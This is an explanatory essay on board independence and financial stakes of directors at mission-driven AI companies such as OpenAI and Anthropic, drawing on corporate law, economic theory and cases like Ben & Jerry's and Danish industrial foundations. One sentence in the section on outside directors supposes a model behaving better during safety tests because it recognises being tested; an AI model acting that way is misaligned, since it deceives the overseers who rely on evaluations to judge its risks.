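# Board composition and independence at mission-driven AI organisations

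## What does a board decide, and what makes a director independent?

A board of directors holds final authority over a corporation. At most companies the shareholders elect the directors, who commonly own shares too. Some organisations that build or study advanced artificial intelligence say they exist to serve a mission, such as making the technology safe, and give power over the organisation to directors or trustees who own no part of it. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial business. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board. Smaller research nonprofits have no shareholders.

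People disagree about whether such boards work. Part of the disagreement is about what particular boards did, but much of it depends on the words "independent" and "disinterested", which sound similar but mean different things.

### What directors decide

Many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, the board nearly always directs the business rather than managing it itself. Directors usually have other jobs, and a chief executive and other officers run the organisation between meetings.

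*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Some major transactions, such as mergers, need a shareholder vote as well as the board's approval. Directors must also make good-faith efforts to see that the company has policies for obeying the law, and must monitor whether senior managers follow them. Charity boards have much the same job. The Oregon Department of Justice (2017) tells charity directors to hire the chief executive, oversee their work and set their salary, which every board member should know.

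California lets a charity's board delegate management to others if they act under the board's "ultimate direction", according to the statute reproduced in the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*. The law firm Adler & Colvin describes a case in which a board gave a manager complete control of the corporation's property and required only periodic reports. The court rejected the arrangement because a board "cannot delegate its function to govern".

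Directors learn most of what they know about an organisation from the people they supervise. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but also expects them to read those reports critically. On a small board, the voting rules can also let very few directors make a decision. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a five-member board three people can meet and two can carry the vote.

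Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a board's decision, even a foolish one, if the directors made it carefully and in good faith and most of them had no conflicting interest in it. Directors breach their duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, and a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages even then, though not for disloyalty. Because courts review so little, it matters a great deal who the directors are and who chose them.

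### Whom directors answer to

In an ordinary company, directors answer to the shareholders. They owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, and holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. At a startup, those holders are often the venture capital firms that financed it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how such investors insist on board seats to protect their money and use them to influence budgets, senior appointments and any sale of the company.

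A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that also has a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its charter. This greatly widens what directors may do but only weakly constrains them. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and they satisfy the balancing requirement if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

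The public also cannot sue over the balance. Only stockholders can, and those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a listed company worth $100 billion, $2 million is 0.002 per cent, so a stock market listing lets far more shareholders sue.

Stockholders elect a PBC's directors, as at any company, but Delaware lets the charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A founder who wants outsiders to control the board can therefore give them a share that carries this right but has almost no economic value.

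Unlike a company, a US charity has no owners. The California Corporations Code states the central rule: "No corporation shall make any distribution." Economists call this the non-distribution constraint. A charity may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not pay the surplus out to those who control it, as a company pays dividends. It also has no shareholders to elect the board. Some charities have voting members who do so. Many have none, and their sitting directors usually choose their own successors, an arrangement known as a self-perpetuating board. Section 5220 of the California code caps directors' terms at four years but allows longer terms at charities without members. A self-perpetuating board is as hard for outsiders to correct as it is for them to capture, and whichever faction holds a majority can choose the directors who will form the next one.

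Charity directors owe their duties to the corporation and, through it, to its charitable purpose. Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, the only parties who can sue over a breach of that purpose are the corporation (or a member in its name), an officer, a director, a person with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the state's Attorney General or someone the Attorney General authorises. The Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charities (California Attorney General, 2024). Under section 5223, a court can also remove a director for fraud, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and a single fellow director can bring the case.

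California's Supreme Court protected that last right in 2023. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero held for a unanimous court that a director who sues and then loses the seat can continue the case. Otherwise, the other directors could end the lawsuit by dropping the plaintiff from the board.

A purpose trust, the least familiar of the three forms, has a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware accepts any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", according to the statute as printed by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue, its founding document can name an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose. If nobody is left to serve, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint one. Under the Delaware General Assembly's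 *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* (2025), the document can also give the enforcer or another person the exclusive right to sue.

Business owners have used purpose trusts to pass on a company without selling it. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that these trusts are attractive because the decision-makers do not gain directly from higher profits. The trustees usually hold and vote the company's shares, and the directors they elect owe the ordinary duties of directors. The trust's founding document determines who picks the trustees. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, compare its trustees to a hospital's directors because the company chose only the first group and sitting trustees appoint new ones. Anthropic and certain long-standing groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust, but humanity, which the trust exists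 to benefit, cannot.

### Four tests of independence

The charity test with the widest reach comes from the US tax authority, the IRS. On Form 990, the annual return that larger charities file, each charity reports how many voting directors are independent. A director qualifies only by meeting four conditions for the whole tax year:

- The charity, or an organisation related to it, did not pay the director as an officer or employee.
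- The director did not earn more than $10,000 from them as a contractor. Reasonable pay for serving on the board does not count.
- Neither the director nor a family member took part in a transaction with the charity large enough to need separate disclosure.
- The same holds for transactions with related organisations.

The IRS illustrates the rule with a law firm that bills a charity $120,000. A director who owns more than 35 per cent of the firm is not independent, but one who works there as a junior lawyer is. Donors remain independent "regardless of the amount of the contribution". The form only records how many directors are independent, so a charity that reports zero breaks no rule. The IRS warns in *Form 990 Part VI* that its definition will differ from others that may apply to the same board, such as those in state law.

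Section 5227 of the California Corporations Code allows "not more than 49 percent" of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", meaning anyone the charity is paying for services rendered in the previous 12 months, and certain relatives of that person, including in-laws. Board fees do not count. The limit allows two interested persons on a five-member board and one on a four-member board. The definition covers pay from the charity for work done for it, so on its face it does not cover a director's shares in the charity's commercial subsidiary. Delaware seems to have no equivalent limit. Independent Sector's *State laws for charitable organizations* (2016), a survey by an association of nonprofits, found no Delaware statute on the independence of charity boards.

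Stock exchanges set the independence test for listed companies. Under Nasdaq's Listing Rule 5605, executives and employees do not count as independent, nor does anyone with a relationship that in the board's opinion would "interfere with the exercise of independent judgment". Whatever the board's opinion, a director is not independent if, within the past three years, the company employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve-month period, excluding board fees. Similar bars apply to directors whose relatives are executives of the company and directors with ties to firms that do substantial business with it. Nasdaq deliberately left share ownership off the list because it believes ownership does not by itself rule out independence.

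Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but it exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds "more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors". Controlled companies are also exempt from the rules on independent pay and nominating committees, though they still need an independent audit committee. The exemption suits a family firm that has floated a minority of its shares, but it can also cover a company where a foundation or trust elects the directors. An arrangement meant to strengthen outside control can therefore release a company from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors.

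The fourth test is that a director hold no financial stake, meaning no shares, options, profit rights or anything else that gains value when the business does well. None of these three rulebooks requires it. Where it exists, an organisation's founders chose to write it into a charter, bylaws or a trust agreement.

### An independent director with $4 million in shares

Suppose a retired executive, Ruiz, joins the board of a listed AI company that is also a public benefit corporation. She has never worked there, has no relatives there and doesn't sell it anything. She owns 40,000 shares worth $100 each, some of which the company granted her as board pay. None of Nasdaq's fixed disqualifications applies to her, and the board classes her as independent.

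The directors must now decide whether to release a new model or hold it back for six months of safety tests. Everyone expects a delay to cut the share price by 15 per cent. If Ruiz votes for the delay and it passes, her shares lose $600,000 in value, while a director who owns no shares loses no money either way.

Delaware law finds no conflict here. When a PBC's directors strike their balance, a director's shares do not "alone" create a conflict of interest, unless they would create one at an ordinary company. At an ordinary company that is sensible enough, since shares tie the director to the people she is there to serve. A PBC's directors have to weigh those people against others, and Ruiz's shares all sit on one side of the scale. So a Delaware court could treat her as disinterested in this decision. In the sense that matters for mission-driven organisations, which is having no financial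 stake in the organisation or in the decision at hand, she is not. (She may vote for the delay anyway. The test measures what she stands to lose, and nobody can inspect her reasons.)

The no-stake test is not simply the toughest of the four. The table applies each test to the same facts, although no real board would face them all. For the two charity tests, "shares" means shares in the charity's commercial subsidiary.

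| Director | Form 990 | California | Nasdaq | No financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns $4 million of shares | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Left a staff job two years ago, kept no shares | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Did $8,000 of consulting this year | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Mother of a staff engineer on $150,000 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Chief executive's friend of twenty years | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the board objects | Passes |

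The no-stake test is the only one that excludes the shareholder, but it excludes no one else. An organisation that relied on it alone could fill its board with former staff and employees' parents.

### Ties that no financial test catches

The friend in the last row is the hard case. The IRS asks charities only about family and business relationships between directors and officers. Sitting together on the board of an outside company is therefore reportable, but having shared a flat at university and holidaying together every summer is not. Nasdaq's catch-all clause could cover such a friendship, but the friend's own colleagues on the board decide whether it does.

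Past employment stops counting in the independence tests after a set period, though loyalty to a former boss, or a grudge against one, may last much longer. It drops out of Form 990 with the next tax year, out of California's count after 12 months and out of Nasdaq's after three years.

Conflicts of interest from shared funders are easier to miss. For example, one foundation might fund both an AI research charity and the think tank that employs one of the charity's directors. The director has no direct financial interest in the charity, but the think tank could lose its grant if the director's vote angers the foundation. A large donor can also sit on the board and still count as independent on Form 990.

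The fixed rules cover what a director has now or had recently, not what the director hopes to get. A director who would like to join the management next year, or to have the company invest in a planned startup, has nothing yet to declare. Delaware's duty of loyalty in principle covers such hopes, since it forbids directors to put any "personal motive" ahead of the corporation. But it applies to a director's conduct only after the event, and someone with the right to sue would have to prove what the director was hoping for.

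Even a director with none of these ties works among people who have a financial stake in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and business partners with large claims on an AI company's future profits "superstakeholders". It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic took power from profit-seeking shareholders but left the mission exposed to these other groups, whose skills and computing resources the companies cannot easily replace. If that is right, a board made up entirely of disinterested directors can still come under heavy pressure from employees and partners who stand to lose a great deal.

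## Why choose directors who have no money at stake?

Companies often pay their directors partly in shares, so that the directors gain when the stockholders do. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it listed this practice among the reasons directors tend to put stockholders first. It set up the trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Both choices rest on the belief that owning shares affects a director's judgement.

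The economics behind that belief is mostly forty or fifty years old and deals largely with managers who cheat or neglect the owners. A company with a mission faces a different problem, so the argument needs some adjusting before it applies.

### Carpets and share prices

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) examines relationships in which one person (the agent) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal). The agent will not always do what the principal would want. The paper defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the value still lost because the agent's decisions are not always the best ones for the principal.

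Their main case is an owner who also runs the firm. While he owns all of it, each dollar the firm spends on thicker office carpets costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 per cent to outsiders, it costs him 95 cents, so he buys a little more carpet. The smaller his share, the less he pays for each dollar of carpet. An ordinary company can respond by watching its managers more closely or by letting them own more of the firm.

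But Jensen and Meckling explicitly assumed that outside owners get only money from the firm. A mission-driven organisation exists to serve people who mostly own no shares in it. From their point of view, the same arithmetic is an argument against directors owning shares, as the example of Ruiz and her $4 million of shares showed.

Public-spirited shareholders may not solve this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their theory, a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. A small shareholder's decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so she feels little responsibility for the pollution and takes the money. Directors who foresee this start polluting first, to keep the bidder away. One defence Hart and Zingales suggest to a founder is an entrenched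 board like that of a charitable foundation.

### Why charities keep their surplus

Charities had settled on directors with no money at stake long before economists explained why. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes Henry Hansmann's 1980 explanation as still the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. A donor who pays for vaccinations in another country usually can't check whether anybody received them, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. If a business provided the vaccinations, its owners could skimp on the vaccine and keep the difference. A charity's managers have less to gain from skimping, because the non-distribution constraint stops them from paying themselves the surplus. Few outsiders can check an AI company's safety tests, so the public is in roughly the same position as the donor.

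*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the theory, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than businesses. It objects to comparing what a charity's manager would gain by cheating with what a business's manager would gain. The objection seems right, because a manager deciding whether to cheat compares cheating with honesty, and a rule that shrinks the profits of cheating may shrink the rewards of honest work too.

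Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, sees a more positive purpose in the ban on distributing profits. On this account, removing the profit motive lets people act directly on non-financial motives through a mission. This depends on having people who already hold such motives, since a ban on payouts can't create them.

### Who proposes and who approves

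In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how organisations survive when the people who make the important decisions bear little of the financial result. They split a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking how it went. The same people usually propose decisions and carry them out, which Fama and Jensen call decision management. They call approving and checking decision control. They argue that organisations of this kind last because they keep management and control in different hands, with some form of board at the top.

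They expected to find the same separation even in small, simple nonprofits, where letting one person do everything would otherwise be more efficient. So on their account a board can do its job without owning anything, provided that the directors who approve a decision are not the managers who proposed it. At an AI company, the chief executive would propose releasing a model and the board would approve or refuse.

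Fama and Jensen's argument is limited by how they measure success. In their account, the organisation that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. An AI company could meet that standard for decades while neglecting its mission.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave another reason for caution about shares. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The more the employer pays for the measured tasks, the more effort the worker moves away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may stop teaching what the tests leave out. A flat salary can then be the better contract, even though the employer can measure part of the work well.

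Shares are an extreme case of an easily measured reward. The market prices them all day, while nobody publishes a price for accidents that did not happen. An organisation cannot add an equally strong bonus for serving the mission, because benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to reward that way, as Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. It can only weaken the financial reward, which frees directors to pursue the mission but gives them no reason to.

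### A vote on delaying a release

A simple model puts these pieces together. A board must decide whether to delay a risky product, and a director votes for the delay if

w × M > e × V + c

where

- M is the gain to the mission from the delay, in dollars of benefit to people outside the company;
- w is the weight the director gives the mission, meaning how much of their own money they would give up for each dollar of that benefit;
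- e is the share of the company the director holds;
- V is the value the company loses through the delay;
- c is what it costs the director, socially and professionally, to vote against colleagues.

If a delay cut the value of a $900 billion company by 2 per cent, a director with 0.01 per cent of the shares would lose $1.8 million from a $90 million holding. A director with no financial stake would lose nothing.

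The remaining numbers are invented, since nobody can measure them. Suppose the delay brings $30 billion of public benefit by avoiding accidents, and each director would give up five cents for every $1,000 of that benefit. The mission side of the inequality is then worth $1.5 million to each director. Suppose also that dissent costs each of them $200,000 in lost invitations to other boards and unpleasantness.

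| Director | Mission (w × M) | Shares (e × V) | Dissent (c) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 0.01% | $1.5 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | Release now |
| No shares | $1.5 million | 0 | $0.2 million | Delay |
| No shares, dissent costs more | $1.5 million | 0 | $2 million | Release now |
| No shares, mission gain only $5 billion | $0.25 million | 0 | $0.2 million | Delay |

The top two rows show the full case for disinterested directors. Both directors care equally about the public and agree on the facts, but only the one without shares votes for a delay whose benefits exceed its costs.

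In the third row, the director owns nothing and still votes for release. Setting e to zero does not change c, and the ties that financial tests miss, such as friendships, shared funders and hopes of a job, all affect the vote through c.

A financial stake does not always distort a director's vote. If dissent had no personal downside, a director who held a stake e of 0.01 per cent in the company and gave the mission a weight w of exactly 0.01 per cent would vote for the delay whenever M was greater than V. An organisation can't plan on this, because it can look up e in the share register but can't look up w.

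Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success did not conflict in most of its daily decisions, and that it expected the trust to concern itself mainly with extreme events and long-range issues. If so, a director's shares may make no difference for years and then matter a great deal in one vote, probably one where V is large.

### Will they do the work?

An old complaint about directors who manage other people's money is that they won't try very hard. Jensen and Meckling open with a passage from Adam Smith, who thought such directors would not watch over a company with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in their own business. Jensen and Meckling suspected that lost effort was a bigger problem than spending on perks such as office carpets. As a manager's stake falls, so does his incentive to look for new opportunities, and he may avoid some simply because learning about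 a new technology is too much trouble. This argument is a problem for anyone who wants a board with no stake to oversee advanced AI, since that job requires learning about new technology.

Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors are motivated by their reputations. Most outside directors of listed companies have their main careers as managers or senior decision-makers in other large organisations, and a board seat lets them show that they are good at overseeing people. They show this more convincingly if the seat pays little. If a board fails so badly that an outsider takes the company over, its directors lose standing with organisations that might hire them.

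This works less well for the boards of mission-driven AI organisations. A bidder can hardly take over a company if a trust or foundation elects most of its directors, so the takeover that is supposed to expose a failed board may never happen. Directors who prevent a disaster also have no visible result to point to.

A better answer is that shares would buy the wrong kind of effort. A director with $90 million in the company will certainly read the sales forecasts. Holmström and Milgrom's model gives no reason to expect the same attention to the safety evaluations, and some reason to expect less. Still, this only shows that shares are a poor cure. The organisation has to find directors who would read the evaluations anyway and then pay for enough of their time. (On a large board each of them can also leave the reading to the others.)

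### Fees, seats and grants

A director without shares may still depend on the pay. Suppose the company pays her $300,000 a year and she expects to serve four more years, so she has $1.2 million to lose. If voting for the delay raises her chance of losing her seat by 50 percentage points, the vote costs her $600,000 on average, on top of the $200,000 for dissent. She would still vote for the delay, but a director who cared half as much about the mission would not.

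Unlike shares, fees do not rise and fall with the company's value, so they enter the model through c and make the director sensitive to the wishes of whoever controls reappointment. If that is the chief executive, the organisation has swapped one bias for another, but the fee may do no harm if a body that shares the organisation's mission makes the decision.

Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors, had one-year terms under the original design. *Amoral Drift* suggests that such short terms give trustees little time to grow loyal to management. It also quotes the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who expected the directors chosen by the trust to remember who nominated them and why. The drawback of short terms is that a trustee who wants to stay must win colleagues' approval again every year.

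Fried and Reiter identify a less obvious stake, which directors can have through a foundation. OpenAI's foundation owns 26 per cent of the commercial company, and the foundation's directors decide which causes receive its money. The directors own none of these shares themselves, but the more the company earns, the more they can give away. If a foundation held 26 per cent of the company in the example, the delay would leave the foundation with about $4.7 billion less. Fried and Reiter expect this incentive to make directors somewhat less willing to sacrifice profit. Unlike a fee, the foundation's stake changes in value with the company, but a test that covers only personal holdings would not count it.

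### Conviction without a brake

Critics usually predict that disinterested directors will do too little because they'll give in to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen but worry at least as much about directors who do too much. They describe directors who appoint their own successors and can overrule investors as "agents without principals". Investors can't replace these directors, who also have no incentive to serve the mission, so they may harm both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, and OpenAI in 2023.

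The last row of the table shows how this could come about. The delay brings $5 billion of benefit and costs the company $18 billion. The director without shares votes for it, but the director with 0.01 per cent would have stopped it. When e is zero, V drops out of the inequality, so the director without shares votes the same way whether the delay costs $18 million or $18 billion.

A director can even benefit from dissenting. If her friends are mostly safety researchers, voting for a delay may win their admiration, so she could support a delay that does nothing for the mission. She may not be aware of this motive. Fried and Reiter remark that people's real motives are often hidden, "sometimes even from themselves".

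Supporters of disinterested boards reply that shareholders have ideologies too, and that giving a zealous director shares doesn't make him less zealous. Some commercial value also counts toward the mission. Anthropic argues that its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which takes commercial revenue, so a director who cares only about the mission should still count some lost revenue as a loss to it. The directors of a public benefit corporation must also by law take stockholders' interests into account, although courts are so deferential that this duty relies mostly on the directors' consciences.

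These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. A financial stake is a crude check on directors, but it gives them a personal share of the loss when a mistaken delay costs the company money. Without it, other people have to provide that check. Fellow directors who disagree with one another can provide some of it, and so can an outside body with the power to remove directors. But if investors control that body, much of the pressure that the design was meant to keep out returns.

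### Shares in other people's hands

An organisation can choose directors without shares far more easily than it can choose engineers without them. *Amoral Drift* explains that a young company rarely has enough cash to pay what scarce specialists can demand, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it offers the specialists a share of its future profits. These stakes can quickly become worth a great deal. In February 2024 OpenAI's staff sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

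Staff can change the effect of a board's vote even though they have no vote themselves. Fried and Reiter note that engineers can take an abandoned project to another firm or start their own. If the whole team would build the same model for a competitor without delay, M is zero or negative, and a director who has no financial stake and cares only about the mission would vote to release. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors they opposed lost their seats within days.

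This seriously limits what any board can do, but it is not a reason to give directors shares. A director with shares would face the same threat from the staff, plus a personal loss. It does suggest that a disinterested board is more useful when competing companies face similar restraints. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two firms have such boards, the others will rush to take up whatever profitable projects those boards turn down.

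### Fees, recusal, caps and pledges

An organisation can keep its directors' finances out of their decisions without forbidding all shareholding. The table shows what the delay in the example would cost a director personally under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Director's own loss | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million in shares | $1.8 million | Everything |
| Same shares, 80% pledged to charity | $360,000 | $1.44 million less for the charities |
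| Holdings capped at $1 million | $20,000 | The cost of dissent |
| $90 million in shares, with recusal | $1.8 million | The director can't vote but may still have influence |
| Fixed cash fee, no shares | Nothing | The fee, if someone can take it away |

Recusal suits occasional conflicts. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that he would step aside whenever its business might overlap with that of his own AI start-up, Sierra. This is manageable because most of OpenAI's decisions have nothing to do with Sierra. A director who owns shares in the company itself has a conflict in every decision that could move their price, including most of the important ones. If four of seven directors own shares and all step aside, three people decide whether to release a model. The four may also have tried to persuade the other three before the meeting.

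Capping directors' holdings can work if the cap is in dollars. Even a limit of 0.01 per cent would allow a holding of $90 million in the example. With the numbers used above, a director would vote for the delay as long as the holding stayed below about $65 million, so a $1 million cap leaves a wide margin. A less public-spirited director would need a lower cap, and the organisation can't tell in advance how public-spirited a director will be. It can also limit the number of directors who hold any stake. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's earlier rules apparently let only a minority of the board have a financial interest.

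Capping investors' returns is a weaker safeguard than choosing directors who have no money at stake. OpenAI's former structure capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift* calculates that for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, the cap would have been $1.3 trillion, so it would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the largest companies in the world. Until investors reach a cap, they lose as much from a delay as they would if there were no cap.

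Pledges to donate shares are the hardest to assess. A director who has promised 80 per cent to charity will keep only a fifth of any gain, but the charities' loss may trouble her more than her own. If she believes that each $5,000 she gives will save a life, the $1.44 million in the table represents 288 deaths, and she may feel morally obliged to vote for release. Her position is then much like that of the foundation directors who decide on grants. She can also break an informal promise, so she has a financial stake in all the shares until she hands them over. An irrevocable transfer to a charity that she doesn't control would solve both problems, but she would then no longer own the shares, and the organisation could simply have chosen a director without any.

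Of these arrangements, only a fixed cash fee keeps the director's finances independent of the company's value and still lets her vote. The fee should be large enough to pay for the hours the work takes and small enough that she could afford to resign. A single long term without reappointment would stop anyone from using the fee to influence her vote, but it would also make a lazy or fanatical director harder to remove.

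## What happened elsewhere when directors without a stake held power?

AI companies have only a few years' experience with boards of directors without a stake. But ordinary listed companies have had independent directors for decades, and charitable foundations have controlled large Danish companies for more than a century. The closest parallel to OpenAI and Anthropic is Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker.

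### Independent directors and profits

By the 1990s, independent directors dominated the boards of American public companies, and many large investors believed that this made the companies better run. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) tested this belief on a large sample of American firms and found that those with more independent boards did no better over the long term. Less profitable firms tended to add independent directors, but the study found no sign that this helped them.

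Comparisons like this are hard to interpret because companies may appoint outsiders when they are already in trouble, which could hide a real benefit from having them. The pattern also varies by period. Between 2003 and 2007, companies with more independent boards had better operating results.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided the problem by studying changes that companies did not choose. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and the main stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors. In 2000, 36 per cent of the firms in the sample would not have met these rules, so many had to bring in outsiders whether or not business was bad. The researchers compared these firms with those that already complied.

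They expected the effect to depend on how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the business. To estimate this, they looked at stock market analysts, who are outsiders too. A company counted as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, or if the analysts' profit forecasts were inaccurate or far apart. In the 2007 draft of the paper, which covers 2,897 firms between 1996 and 2005, adding outside directors made no difference on average, but that average combined two opposite effects. The table shows what happened when the proportion of outsiders rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between boards.

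| Measure of performance | Companies easy to learn about | Companies hard to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a percentage of assets | Up 1.6 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Market value relative to assets (Tobin's Q) | Up 11% | Down 17.8% |

A short model explains the result. Let C be what it costs an outsider to learn the business, and let V_out and V_in be the company's value when outsiders or insiders control the board. The gain from outside control is

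Δ(C) = V_out(C) − V_in(C)

Insiders know the business but may use their control to benefit themselves. Outsiders have less to gain from doing so, but they make worse decisions when the business is hard to learn. The harder it is to learn, the less shareholders gain from having outsiders in charge, and beyond some point they are better off with insiders.

Outside directors probably find it hard to learn what they need to know about an AI company. A director who has run a hospital can judge a budget, but to judge a safety evaluation she needs to know whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model misbehave, and whether the model behaved better because it recognised the test. Few analysts follow a company before it lists its shares. After it lists, they forecast its earnings, which does little to help directors judge the dangers of its next model.

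Duchin and colleagues measured profit and share value, so their findings don't mean that AI companies should fill their boards with their own executives. If V measured service to a mission instead, insiders with large shareholdings would probably score worse. C* would then be higher, though nobody has measured by how much, and outside control could be worthwhile even at a company that is hard to understand. An organisation can also lower C by choosing directors with technical training or giving the board its own expert staff.

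The study is only indirect evidence about disinterested directors, because its outside directors had no job at the company or business ties to it but could own its shares. Another problem is that some firms met the new rules just by reclassifying directors they already had, according to *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017). This should be less of a problem for Duchin and colleagues, who took their classifications from a data provider rather than from the companies.

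### Professors who control a brewery

The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and later left it his brewery. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's directors from among its own members, so professors ultimately decide who runs Carlsberg. Another Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. That foundation holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three-quarters of the votes.

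Agency-cost theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer when the company does well. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing this prediction. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose compared companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well as the others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which Thomsen wrote with three colleagues, found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrow less than others, keep their managers longer and are more likely to survive.

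Survival is an ambiguous measure of success. A company can disappear because it went bankrupt or because a competitor bought it for a good price. A foundation that refuses to sell its company prevents the second outcome, even when a sale would be better for everyone.

Selection could also explain much of the gap, because founders give foundations their successful companies, often after decades of profit. Suppose a country has 1,000 companies. Two hundred are strong and have a 50 per cent chance of surviving another 40 years, while the other 800 are weak and have a 5 per cent chance. If founders give 50 of the strong companies to foundations, about 25 of those will survive. Of the remaining 950, about 115 will survive, or 12 per cent. The foundation-owned companies would survive at about four times the rate of the others, even though foundation ownership has no effect on survival in this example.

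Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes part of this bias, but researchers can't observe everything the founder knew about the company. The evidence on returns has the same weakness. It is stronger evidence that foundation ownership doesn't ruin companies than that it improves them.

A charitable trust that supports a school for poor children controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they would try to sell the company, and its share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them. The trustees gave up and the price dropped to $65. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. Buyers usually pay extra for control of any company, so not all of that loss reflects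 how the trust ran Hershey. Still, a foundation-controlled company can apparently match its competitors and yet be worth much less than it would be to another owner.

### The board that came with the ice cream

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made it almost as well known for its progressive politics as for its ice cream. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board, which Fried and Reiter describe in detail.

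Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors, at first people from the old board, held the other nine. Only the independent directors could elect or remove one another, so Unilever could not replace them even though it owned all the shares.

These directors had limited powers. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. They also controlled the company's charitable giving. Unilever appointed the chief executive, ran the finances and operations, and kept every power the agreement did not give to the board. The founding documents listed 11 priorities for the mission, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The mission could evolve, but only in keeping with its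 history, and the company's articles described it as both progressive and "nonpartisan".

For two decades Unilever and the directors kept their arguments private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. The directors also considered suing Unilever at times.

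The open conflict began over Israel. A businessman named Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, and activists wanted him to stop selling it in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board, which Anuradha Mittal chaired, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements without also stopping in Israel.

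In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board publicly disowned that promise.

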